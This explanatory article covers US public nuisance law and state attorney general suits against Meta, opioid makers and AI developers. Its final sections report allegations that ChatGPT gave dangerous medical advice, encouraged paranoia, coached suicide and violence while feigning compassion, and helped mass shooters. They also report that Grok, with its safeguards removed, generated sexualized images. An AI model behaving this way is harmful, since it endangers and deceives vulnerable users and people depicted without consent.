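# Public nuisance and state attorney general lawsuits against AI developers

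## What is a public nuisance suit, and why can a state attorney general bring one?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to travel a road or swim at a public beach. A public nuisance suit asks a court to end the interference and to make whoever caused it repair the continuing harm, a remedy called abatement. In the United States the plaintiff is usually a government, and in many of the largest cases it is a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Attorneys general have used the claim against tobacco companies, opioid makers and Meta. In November 2026 California's attorney general made the same claim against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

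Public nuisance began in medieval England as a way for the Crown to clear roads and waterways, according to the law professor Leslie Kendrick in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023). It was originally a crime, and by the eighteenth century it covered acts as varied as keeping hogs in a market town, throwing fireworks in the street and eavesdropping. American states inherited it and used it against polluters. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the US Supreme Court to stop two Tennessee copper companies from sending sulphurous fumes across the border.

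### The definition

American courts commonly quote the definition of public nuisance in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. William Prosser, who drafted the section on public nuisance, proposed in 1970 to define it as a "criminal interference" with a public right. Some institute members objected that this would hold back environmental suits, and Prosser resigned. The final text of 1979, section 821B, replaced "criminal" with "unreasonable", which allows a court to find a public nuisance in conduct that no legislature has outlawed.

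Section 821B lists three circumstances, any of which may make an interference unreasonable:

- The conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute, ordinance or regulation forbids the conduct.
- The conduct is continuing or has a lasting effect, and the actor knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

Statutory definitions of public nuisance vary by state. Under New Mexico's section 30-8-1, a public nuisance is anything that affects "any number of citizens" and either injures public health, safety, morals or welfare or interferes with public rights. Despite the phrase "any number," New Mexico courts generally require an effect on a considerable number of people or on the wider community. Unlike the common law, the body of rules built up by judges, the statute also requires the defendant to have acted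 knowingly and without lawful authority. Judge Bryan Biedscheid set out these rules for New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling in the state's suit against Meta.

California defines a public nuisance in two sections of its Civil Code, both of which Kendrick quotes. Section 3479 defines a nuisance as anything that is injurious to health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, or that unlawfully obstructs waterways, parks or streets. Section 3480 makes a nuisance public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

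Courts also distinguish a nuisance per se, which is a nuisance at all times and in any surroundings, from a nuisance in fact, which becomes one because of where it is or how someone runs it. In 1941, a West Virginia court held that brothels were nuisances per se. A horse corral is harmless on a ranch, but a New Mexico trial court found one in a residential area to be a public nuisance because of its noise, flies and filth. Suits against large companies usually resemble the corral case, since the state objects to how the company makes, markets or runs something otherwise lawful.

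In *The New Public Nuisance* (2023), the law professor Thomas Merrill mainly objects that the definition is so broad that nobody can tell what it forbids. He asks whether convenience stores would be liable for selling sugary drinks to children. The Restatement's own commentary partly supports him: outside the traditional categories and conduct banned by legislation, a court is acting "without an established and recognized standard". Merrill would therefore limit the claim to those categories and any that legislatures add. Kendrick answers that every traditional category was once new, and that legislatures that passed such broad statutes can reasonably be understood to have left the details to judges. Merrill's objection is strongest where the defendant broke no other law. In the Meta case, by contrast, a jury had already found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection statute, and the judge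 counted them as evidence that the company's conduct was unreasonable.

### What makes a right public

The Restatement's commentary uses a polluted stream to explain what a public right is. Pollution that deprives fifty or a hundred downstream landowners of water for their land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes one if it closes a public bathing beach or kills the fish in a navigable stream, because every member of the community then loses the right to swim or fish there.

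The landowners' claim would be for private nuisance, which protects the use and enjoyment of land. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1690* (2012) describes a private nuisance as any nuisance outside the public definition. A public nuisance does not have to involve land. In 1940 New Mexico's Supreme Court held that an unskilled person practising medicine "among the people generally" could be a public nuisance because he endangered the health of a whole community.

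Product liability also differs from public nuisance in what the plaintiff must prove. Suppose the pollutant is a solvent and the defendant is its manufacturer. A landowner who fell ill and sued for product liability would generally have to prove that the solvent was defective and caused the illness. A state suing for public nuisance would point to the closed beach and the manufacturer's part in closing it. *The Historical Development of Public Nuisance* (Worden, Foley and colleagues, 2024), a critical history by lawyers writing for a product liability roundtable, describes how this route helped states in the tobacco suits of the 1990s. The states did not have to prove a defect or trace particular illnesses to particular companies, and the companies could no longer argue that smokers shared the blame.

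The plaintiff must still prove causation. In the lead paint case *People v. ConAgra*, a California appeals court asked whether the manufacturers' wrongful promotion of the paint was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, meaning that it contributed materially alongside other causes. That test is easier to meet than one that requires matching each victim to a manufacturer. Some courts have refused to apply nuisance law to products for this reason. In a 1993 asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance law would become a "monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

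Courts disagree most about what counts as a public right. On a narrow reading, the term covers only indivisible resources that everyone shares, such as air, water and public roads. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta*, a suit against the gun industry, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the public has no right to be free from the threat that someone will misuse a legal product. The First Judicial District Court in New Mexico read the term more broadly in a case against Meta. Meta argued that its services were private, and thousands of separately injured teenagers do look rather like the fifty landowners. The judge replied that the harm had spread into schools, hospitals and police work, which the whole public relies on. He also held that a threat to the community's health and safety was enough, even if no shared resource was involved. A court hearing a nuisance claim against an AI developer would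 have to choose between these readings.

### Who may sue

A private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, meaning one different in kind from the public's. A driver who falls into a trench in the highway has a special injury, but one who has to detour around it has the same complaint as every other driver. California applies this rule in section 3493 of its civil code, which requires that the nuisance be "specially injurious" to the person suing (Justia, *2009 California Civil Code*, 2009).

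An attorney general who sues to end a public nuisance does not have to show a special injury, because the right belongs to the public, which the attorney general represents. One of the two possible sources of authority to sue is a statute. California's section 3494, which Counsel Stack's *California § 3494* (2026) dates to 1872, allows "any public body or officer authorized thereto by law" to abate a public nuisance. New Mexico's section 30-8-8 is broader and allows any public officer or private citizen to sue for abatement in the state's name.

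The other source is parens patriae (literally "parent of the nation"), a state's standing to sue to protect its residents' general welfare. No legislature has to grant this standing. Public nuisance suits were an early example, and Kendrick argues that they became the template for later parens patriae suits, including the tobacco and opioid litigation, regardless of what other claims the states added.

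The distinction rarely matters in state court when a statute names the officer who can sue and the remedy. It matters when no statute covers the case, or when a state sues in federal court and has to show a stake of its own. For parens patriae standing, the US Supreme Court requires the state to have an interest apart from those of particular private parties, such as the health and well-being of residents in general. The distinction can also affect whether the state can recover damages. An officer suing under a nuisance statute gets the remedies in that statute, and New Mexico's provides for abatement without mentioning damages. Even at common law, a state seeking damages may have to satisfy the special injury rule, which does not apply when an attorney general seeks abatement. When New Mexico sought damages for polluted groundwater, a federal court required it to prove a discrete physical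 or financial loss of its own, separate from the injury to the public.

### What a court can order

States usually plead nuisance together with a claim under a consumer protection statute, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A state that brings both claims can seek four remedies.

| Remedy | What the defendant must do | Direction | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop the conduct, or carry out specified repairs | Forward | The steps needed to end the nuisance |
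| Abatement fund | Pay in advance for the work of abatement | Forward | The estimated cost of that work |
| Damages | Compensate for losses already suffered | Back | The losses the plaintiff proves |
| Civil penalties | Pay the state for each violation of the consumer protection statute | Back | The number of violations and the amount for each |

Abatement is meant to end an ongoing harm or prevent a future one, so a New Mexico court can order it before any damage occurs if a nuisance is "highly probable". If the danger is only a possibility, the plaintiff may have to wait for the harm and then claim damages, which compensate for a loss that has already happened.

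Abatement can still be expensive. After a city's sewage plant contaminated groundwater, the New Mexico Supreme Court in 1974 upheld an order that made the city improve its sewage treatment, lay new water lines and connect customers free of charge. With an abatement fund, the defendant provides the money and others do the work. This looks much like damages, but the *ConAgra* court distinguished the two by timing. Manufacturers could be made to pay in advance for the removal of lead paint, but a public body could not recover what it had already spent on removal. The First Judicial District Court found no New Mexico precedent for an abatement fund and relied on *ConAgra* and other out-of-state rulings to create the fund.

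The label also affects where the money goes. The tobacco companies' payments under their 1998 settlement were supposed to cover the cost of smoking-related illness. But Kendrick cites a federal audit that found that, from 2000 to 2005, states put 30% of the money into health care and 22.9% into general budget shortfalls. A court that sets up an abatement fund can require the money to be spent on addressing the nuisance.

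Consumer protection claims avoid most of these difficulties. The attorney general has to prove unfair or deceptive conduct but does not have to identify a public right. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, says attorneys general bring such suits weekly, against small businesses as well as large ones. The penalties can grow very large because they apply to each violation. In New Mexico, the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. That sum punishes past violations, and the state needed its nuisance claim to obtain a fund for treatment and prevention. Pleading both claims also protects a state if a judge rejects the nuisance theory altogether.

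### Why states hire private firms

Cases of this size can overwhelm a government law office, so many states hire private firms to help run them. The firms usually work for a contingency fee, meaning they get a share of whatever the state recovers and no fee if it recovers nothing. Bloomberg Law explains in *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* that this arrangement gives states access to specialists and lets them bring cases they might otherwise lack the resources for.

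The percentages vary. Bloomberg Law found that Edelson, a firm that worked on state cases against TikTok, typically took 20%. Mike Scarcella of Reuters reported that Motley Rice, which represented New Mexico against Meta, would receive 7% of the state's recovery and must ask the court for its fee after the appeals. Texas settled a privacy suit against Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024, and ProPublica reported that the state's outside firm, Keller Postman, billed $97 million, or about 7% of the settlement.

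The arrangement gives a private firm a financial interest in how the state uses its power to sue. Merrill calls these cases joint ventures, says they are nearly always brought against wealthy defendants, and argues that the fee depends on seeking money instead of an order to stop the conduct. Kendrick, who defends public nuisance suits in general, agrees that officials seem to prefer cases that pay, but she points out that the most lucrative defendants may also be those that cost the public most.

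Courts have responded by requiring public officials to stay in charge. In 2003, a Rhode Island court rejected a contract that let private lawyers decide whom to sue and for what. California's Supreme Court barred contingency-fee lawyers from a public nuisance suit in 1985, but largely retreated in 2010, allowing them where government lawyers supervise the work. Some states have also added rules. An Iowa statute requires standard terms in contracts with private lawyers, according to an agreement between the Iowa Attorney General's Office and Keller Postman. In New Mexico, an earlier contract behind a settlement with the pharmacy chain Walgreens put no limit on fees. The current attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has since introduced strict limits, his spokesperson told The Durango Herald.

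## What did the opioid and social media cases win and lose?

### Lead paint

In *People v. ConAgra*, one of the precedents for New Mexico's abatement fund, ten cities and counties sued ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams over old paint inside homes. A trial court ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund, and in November 2017 the California Court of Appeal upheld most of that order.

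By then the paint had been on people's walls for decades and the companies had no control over it. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had thrown out a similar verdict in 2008 partly for that reason. The California court instead found the companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they actually knew of the hazard (Neltner, 2017, *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*). No statute or regulation had to declare the paint unlawful first, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017).

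The companies also argued that each should be liable only for its own share of the problem. The court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue" and that a company could be liable for the whole nuisance if its promotion was a substantial factor in creating it. But the court found too little evidence that the promotion had affected homes built after 1950, and it told the trial judge to recalculate the fund without them. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, just over a quarter of the original amount.

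A summary on the legal news site Mondaq said the ruling departed from appellate courts in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue. In its petition to the US Supreme Court, ConAgra (2018) objected that California had imposed huge retroactive liability without proof that the companies had caused any identifiable injury. It also argued that punishing advertising without proof that anyone had relied on it violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so it did not rule on either objection.

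### Opioids

The opioid cases brought in far more money, almost all of it through settlements. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest US drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay states and local governments up to $26 billion. Later deals with pharmacy chains and other drug makers raised the national total above $50 billion. The 2021 agreements require governments to spend at least 85% of the settlement money on responding to the epidemic, a restriction that the tobacco settlement lacked. Because the companies admitted no wrongdoing and the governments had pleaded other claims besides nuisance, the totals are weak evidence that the nuisance claims would have survived in court.

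In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million abatement order over the company's marketing of opioids. It held that Oklahoma's nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The court reasoned that products rarely interfere with a public right and that a manufacturer cannot clean up a nuisance involving goods it no longer controls. It also worried that companies would remain liable forever for products they had sold.

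Ohio's Supreme Court reached a similar result in December 2024. Two counties had won $650 million in federal court from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, whose pharmacies had dispensed the pills. The justices held that the state's product liability statute had abolished common law nuisance claims over the sale of products, even when the plaintiff asks only for abatement. The ruling is narrower than Oklahoma's, whose reasoning a court in any state could adopt, because it depends on the wording of Ohio's statute.

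The distributors' main trial victory came in West Virginia, but they have since lost it. According to the Fourth Circuit's (2025) summary, the city of Huntington and the surrounding county alleged that the three distributors repeatedly shipped more opioids to pharmacies than legitimate use could explain. After a trial with 70 witnesses, a federal judge ruled for the distributors in 2022. The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled substance could create a public nuisance. In May 2025, a majority of that court declined to answer, citing disputed facts, the law firm Dechert reported.

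So the federal judges had to predict how the state court would have ruled. In October 2025 they held that over-distribution of opioids can be a public nuisance in West Virginia, and that a court can make a defendant pay for abatement, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025). They did not find the distributors liable, but sent the case back to the trial court, where the plaintiffs have proposed a $2.5 billion abatement plan, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025).

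In *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, Alexander (2025) criticized the Fourth Circuit for broadening state law when federal courts are supposed to leave that to the states. He also cited the newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which describes public nuisance as a poor fit for harm from products. In *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond*, Abney and Kalas (2025) noted that most courts had been sceptical of such suits. Alexander's first criticism has some force, since West Virginia's own court could still disagree with the Fourth Circuit's prediction of state law.

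### The suits against social media companies

Unlike a paint or drug maker, a social media company still controls its product after people start using it. It can change the product overnight, so the objection about control that mattered so much in Oklahoma largely doesn't apply.

Even so, most states built their cases on other laws. In 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it knowingly designed features of Instagram and Facebook to addict children. By the time of trial, 29 states were part of that case and eight others had suits in their own courts, according to Fortune (2026). California sued under its false advertising and unfair competition laws and the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. In October 2024, thirteen states and the District of Columbia filed coordinated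 suits against TikTok, again mainly under consumer protection law.

New Mexico sued Meta on its own in December 2023 and pleaded public nuisance alongside its consumer protection claims. Meta removed the suit to federal court within two weeks, but the case returned to state court, where Judge Biedscheid split the trial in two. A jury heard the consumer protection claims in February and March 2026 and imposed the $375 million penalty. The judge kept most of the evidence about statewide harm from the jurors to avoid confusing them. He then heard the nuisance claim himself over three weeks in May and ruled on August 6.

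### How New Mexico proved a nuisance

The judge based his ruling on a comparison from Meta's lawyers. They argued that if a factory's smoke harms a town, a court may make the owner stop the emissions and cure the existing harm, but it may not demolish the factory, obstruct its production or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke did not cause. The judge agreed, and treated Facebook and Instagram as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and child sexual exploitation as the pollution.

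The comparison helped Meta limit the remedy, but it also helped the state establish a public right. Smoke is a public problem because it leaves the factory, and New Mexico had witnesses who described harm well beyond the apps:

- **Schools:** a state education official testified that every superintendent in New Mexico had reported problems with social media. One former principal said she spent school days "fighting with Instagram" to get problems dealt with.
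- **Hospitals:** a child psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for psychiatric beds.
- **Police:** about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation required officers to get a warrant before reading them, because no one at Meta had reviewed them first. A police commander called most of the reports "junk tips".

The state also had to prove causation. Its expert Zachary Ward analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, he put the share at 21%. Another expert, Jean Twenge, cited experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed. Meta's documents also supported the state's case. In a June 2019 document, staff wrote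 that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use.

Three of Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with clinical experience and state data. Another Meta witness criticized Ward's analysis, but the judge called that witness's presentation of the data incomplete.

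Meta's scientific objection had some merit, because a survey taken at a single moment cannot show by itself whether social media made students depressed or depressed students spent more time online. Ward adjusted for other factors that the survey recorded and drew on outside studies, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. His estimates also covered social media as a whole. The judge accepted that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps, and that Snapchat is the main platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. To connect the harm to Meta, the judge relied on Twenge's testimony about its platforms and on educators who named Instagram as their biggest problem.

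He then used *ConAgra* to hold that other companies' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta. He also held that New Mexico's poverty and shortage of mental health care did not excuse it, drawing on the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from injury law, under which a defendant who hurts an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury.

The judge also reasoned, without relying on Ward's percentages, that more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a "highly probable result" of designing apps to hold teenagers' attention at all hours. That finding could matter on appeal if the statistics are challenged.

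### Design and content

Meta's main defence was Section 230, the federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by others. New Mexico anticipated this defence, so its complaint targeted the way Meta designed and maintained its products rather than suing Meta as a publisher, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

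The test is whether the defendant allegedly broke a duty that comes from its role as a publisher. Judge Biedscheid found no binding New Mexico decision on similar facts, so he looked to other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that a Snapchat speed filter and reward system encouraged dangerous behavior. In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a claim that TikTok had built addictive features to keep young users on the app. A third court treated TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old as the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. Biedscheid concluded that New Mexico's claim also concerned design rather than users' posts.

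But the distinction became harder to maintain when the judge turned to remedies. He found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contributed to compulsive use, so the state could use them to prove the nuisance. He still refused to restrict them because they determine how users see other people's content, and an order against them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment.

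### What the judge ordered

New Mexico asked for $3.7 billion from Meta (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
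| Implementation and evaluation | $9 million |

The state's expert had designed a 15-year plan, partly because training enough mental health workers takes years. The judge allowed only five years, reasoning that a 15-year plan would go beyond abatement by paying to treat harm that does not yet exist. He also refused to order funding for new hospitals or clinics.

Then he reduced the fund again because other platforms shared responsibility, even though Meta had not shown how to divide the harm. This is hard to reconcile with *ConAgra*, which he had just used to reject shared responsibility as a defence to liability. He cited fairness and Meta's market share but did not give the percentage he used.

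The order also requires changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. Meta must:

- limit users under 18 to a combined 90 hours a month on the two apps;
- stop most push notifications to them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- hide "like" counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise;
- keep their accounts private by default, never recommend them to adults they are not connected to, and block messages from such adults;
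- ask suspected under-13s for proof of age and mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days;
- disable all accounts of any adult who sexually exploits a child on the platforms;
- have a person review reports of new child abuse material before they go to the national clearinghouse that passes them to police;
- show regular notices about risks and safety tools, and fund a public education campaign.

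The court's order has a separate section on AI chatbots. Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and must stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. At trial, Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. The judge was not persuaded, because Meta had also spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. He held that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

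Meta had proposed many of the changes itself, and the judge rejected several of the state's larger requests. He would not order stricter age checks, because COPPA limits the data Meta can collect from children and because restricting only one company would push users to its rivals. He called the state's proposals on algorithms vague and compared them to putting a factory in receivership. He also declined to appoint a monitor.

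According to KANW (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office's ability to protect children online. His department has since asked the state legislature to require age verification.

Before the ruling, Meta told the court that building separate apps for one state made no economic or engineering sense, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. It also said the state was unfairly singling it out. The order set no general deadline for the changes, as PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted. The five-year compliance period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. According to Searchlight New Mexico, by August 26 Meta had said it would appeal but had not filed, and it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop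 the state from collecting in the meantime.

### The multistate settlement

On the same day, eight days after the federal trial began, Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The deal is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

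Meta must pay the multistate group $12.19 billion over ten years, but it owes the rest of that money only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Scientific American identified those platforms as YouTube and TikTok. The condition gives Meta a reason to want its competitors under the same restrictions and addresses its complaint about being singled out.

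The settlement includes several terms that Judge Biedscheid had refused to order or had not considered. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists an independent auditor and an option for teenagers to have a feed not personalized by an algorithm. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. If other platforms join, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also stop offering minors image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A company can agree to such terms without a court deciding whether Section 230 or the First Amendment would let a judge impose them.

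A New Mexico state senator asked whether her state would have been better off joining the other states' settlement. At least financially, New Mexico did well on its own, with $942 million in penalties and abatement, or roughly $440 per resident. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion from the settlement, or about $40 to $55 per resident. But an appeals court could still reduce or cancel New Mexico's award, and the settlement still needed a federal judge's approval when the states announced it.

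The states also have less secure control over how the settlement money will be spent. California's share is earmarked for addressing harm to young people from social media, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. The New Mexico judge kept control of the abatement fund and planned further hearings on how the state could draw from it.

The largest sums came from claims other than public nuisance. The multistate settlement resolved consumer protection and child privacy claims. In October 2026, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is about 44 times the abatement fund. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts remain open because the states' settlement does not directly affect them, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion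 Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

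## Which AI companies have states sued, and what do the suits claim?

At least thirteen states sued AI companies between January and November 2026. Most relied on consumer protection law. Only Florida and California are known to have added public nuisance claims.

| State | Defendants | Filed in 2026 | Main claims | Public nuisance | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character Technologies | January 8 | Consumer protection, data privacy | None reported | Company in bankruptcy |
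| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 1 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud | Yes | Back in state court after removal |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | October 14 | Consumer protection | None reported | Pending |
| California | OpenAI | November 16 | Unfair competition | Yes | Pending |
| Virginia and Oregon, separately | SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and others | November 23 | Consumer protection | None reported | Pending |

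### Kentucky and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Kentucky brought the first state suit over a chatbot, against Character Technologies. The company runs Character.AI, where people chat with bots that play cartoon characters, celebrities and, in some cases, therapists or doctors. Kentucky alleges that the company did not get verifiable parental consent for children under 13. It also alleges that the company improved its model using what minors confided to the bots and concealed this, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

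In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its measures more conservative than its peers' in many respects.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the case objecting that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several of these states had been investigating the company since a 2024 wrongful death suit over a child's suicide.

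Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but a government can keep suing to enforce its consumer laws. It must still collect any money judgment through the bankruptcy, along with the other creditors, and in this case there may be little to collect. The winning bids for the company's assets total just over $52 million, and a penalty the size of New Mexico's against Meta would be about seven times that. An order to change the chatbots would also achieve little if the company no longer owned them.

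That made the terms of the sale more important to the states than the lawsuit. Character.AI planned to sell private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said the company had promised users not to sell their data. Under federal bankruptcy law, a company that made such a promise needs a judge's approval to break it, and a privacy ombudsman must be appointed first. The judge cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would violate another law.

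In November, 42 attorneys general tried to show this by arguing that state law barred the sale of the chats, especially those containing sensitive data or written when the users were minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). They also argued that any buyer would have to keep the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Its $10 million offer put no limits on how it could use or resell the data. The judge let the bid stand on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

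Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that it was not selling to a data buyer and that the new owner would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states appear to have won at least that concession. But the announcement does not mention chats that people now over 18 wrote as minors. The buyer also gets the AI models, and the states had asked the court to exclude any trained on sensitive data. As Jones points out, deleting a chat does not prove that a model trained on it has lost the information. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

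### The consumer protection suits against OpenAI and SpaceX

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day as the first Character.AI notice. They accuse the company of breaking their consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults in pursuit of profit, according to Phillips (2026) in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, summarized the allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

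Florida had pleaded nuisance on similar facts four months earlier, so the eight states had a model to follow. But consumer protection law fits these allegations better, because the states don't have to show that many private conversations, each harmful in its own way, together interfere with a public right. Even West Virginia relied mainly on consumer protection law, even though the Fourth Circuit had read the state's nuisance law broadly a year earlier.

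The states reportedly want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can assure their alignment, meaning that the models reliably act as their developers intend. This request goes far beyond the usual consumer case, and it is hard to see how it follows from a claim that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT. It is closer to California's later suit, which treats the development of new models as a danger in itself.

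Virginia and Oregon also used their consumer protection statutes to sue over Grok, a chatbot available through Elon Musk's social network X. The defendants include X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary SpaceXSI. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, and by January people were using it to make realistic sexualized images of others. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

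Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a "lagging product". SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors abhorrent. It blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections.

Consumer protection law mainly covers how a business treats its customers, and the people in those images may never have used Grok. In that respect, nuisance law would arguably fit the Grok cases better than the ChatGPT cases.

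### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. Its outside lawyers come from Keller Postman, the firm that represented Texas in its privacy suit against Meta. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts:

- **Counts I to IV** allege violations of the state's consumer protection statute: unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and the unlawful collection of children's data.
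- **Counts V and VI** allege negligence and gross negligence.
- **Counts VII and VIII** allege strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, for ChatGPT's design and for a failure to warn users.
- **Count IX** alleges that OpenAI, but not Altman, fraudulently described ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.
- **Count X** alleges a public nuisance.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, weakened users' critical thinking and addicted minors. It contrasts these harms with OpenAI's marketing, including the statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and a campaign that showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The study also covered other chatbots, so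 the figure is only rough evidence of ChatGPT's error rate.

Florida bases its case against Altman on his own decisions, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Several of the people whose cases the state describes were using that model. In the complaint, Florida quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI would learn how to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low", and responds that the stakes were not low for the people harmed.

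In Count X, Florida adds few new facts and alleges that the conduct in the other nine counts is a public nuisance that injured the public's rights to health, safety and peace throughout the state. It relies on two Florida statutes and the common law to define a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. These allegations are enough to plead the claim, but at trial Florida would need evidence like New Mexico's testimony from schools and hospitals to show that the harm had spread beyond individual users.

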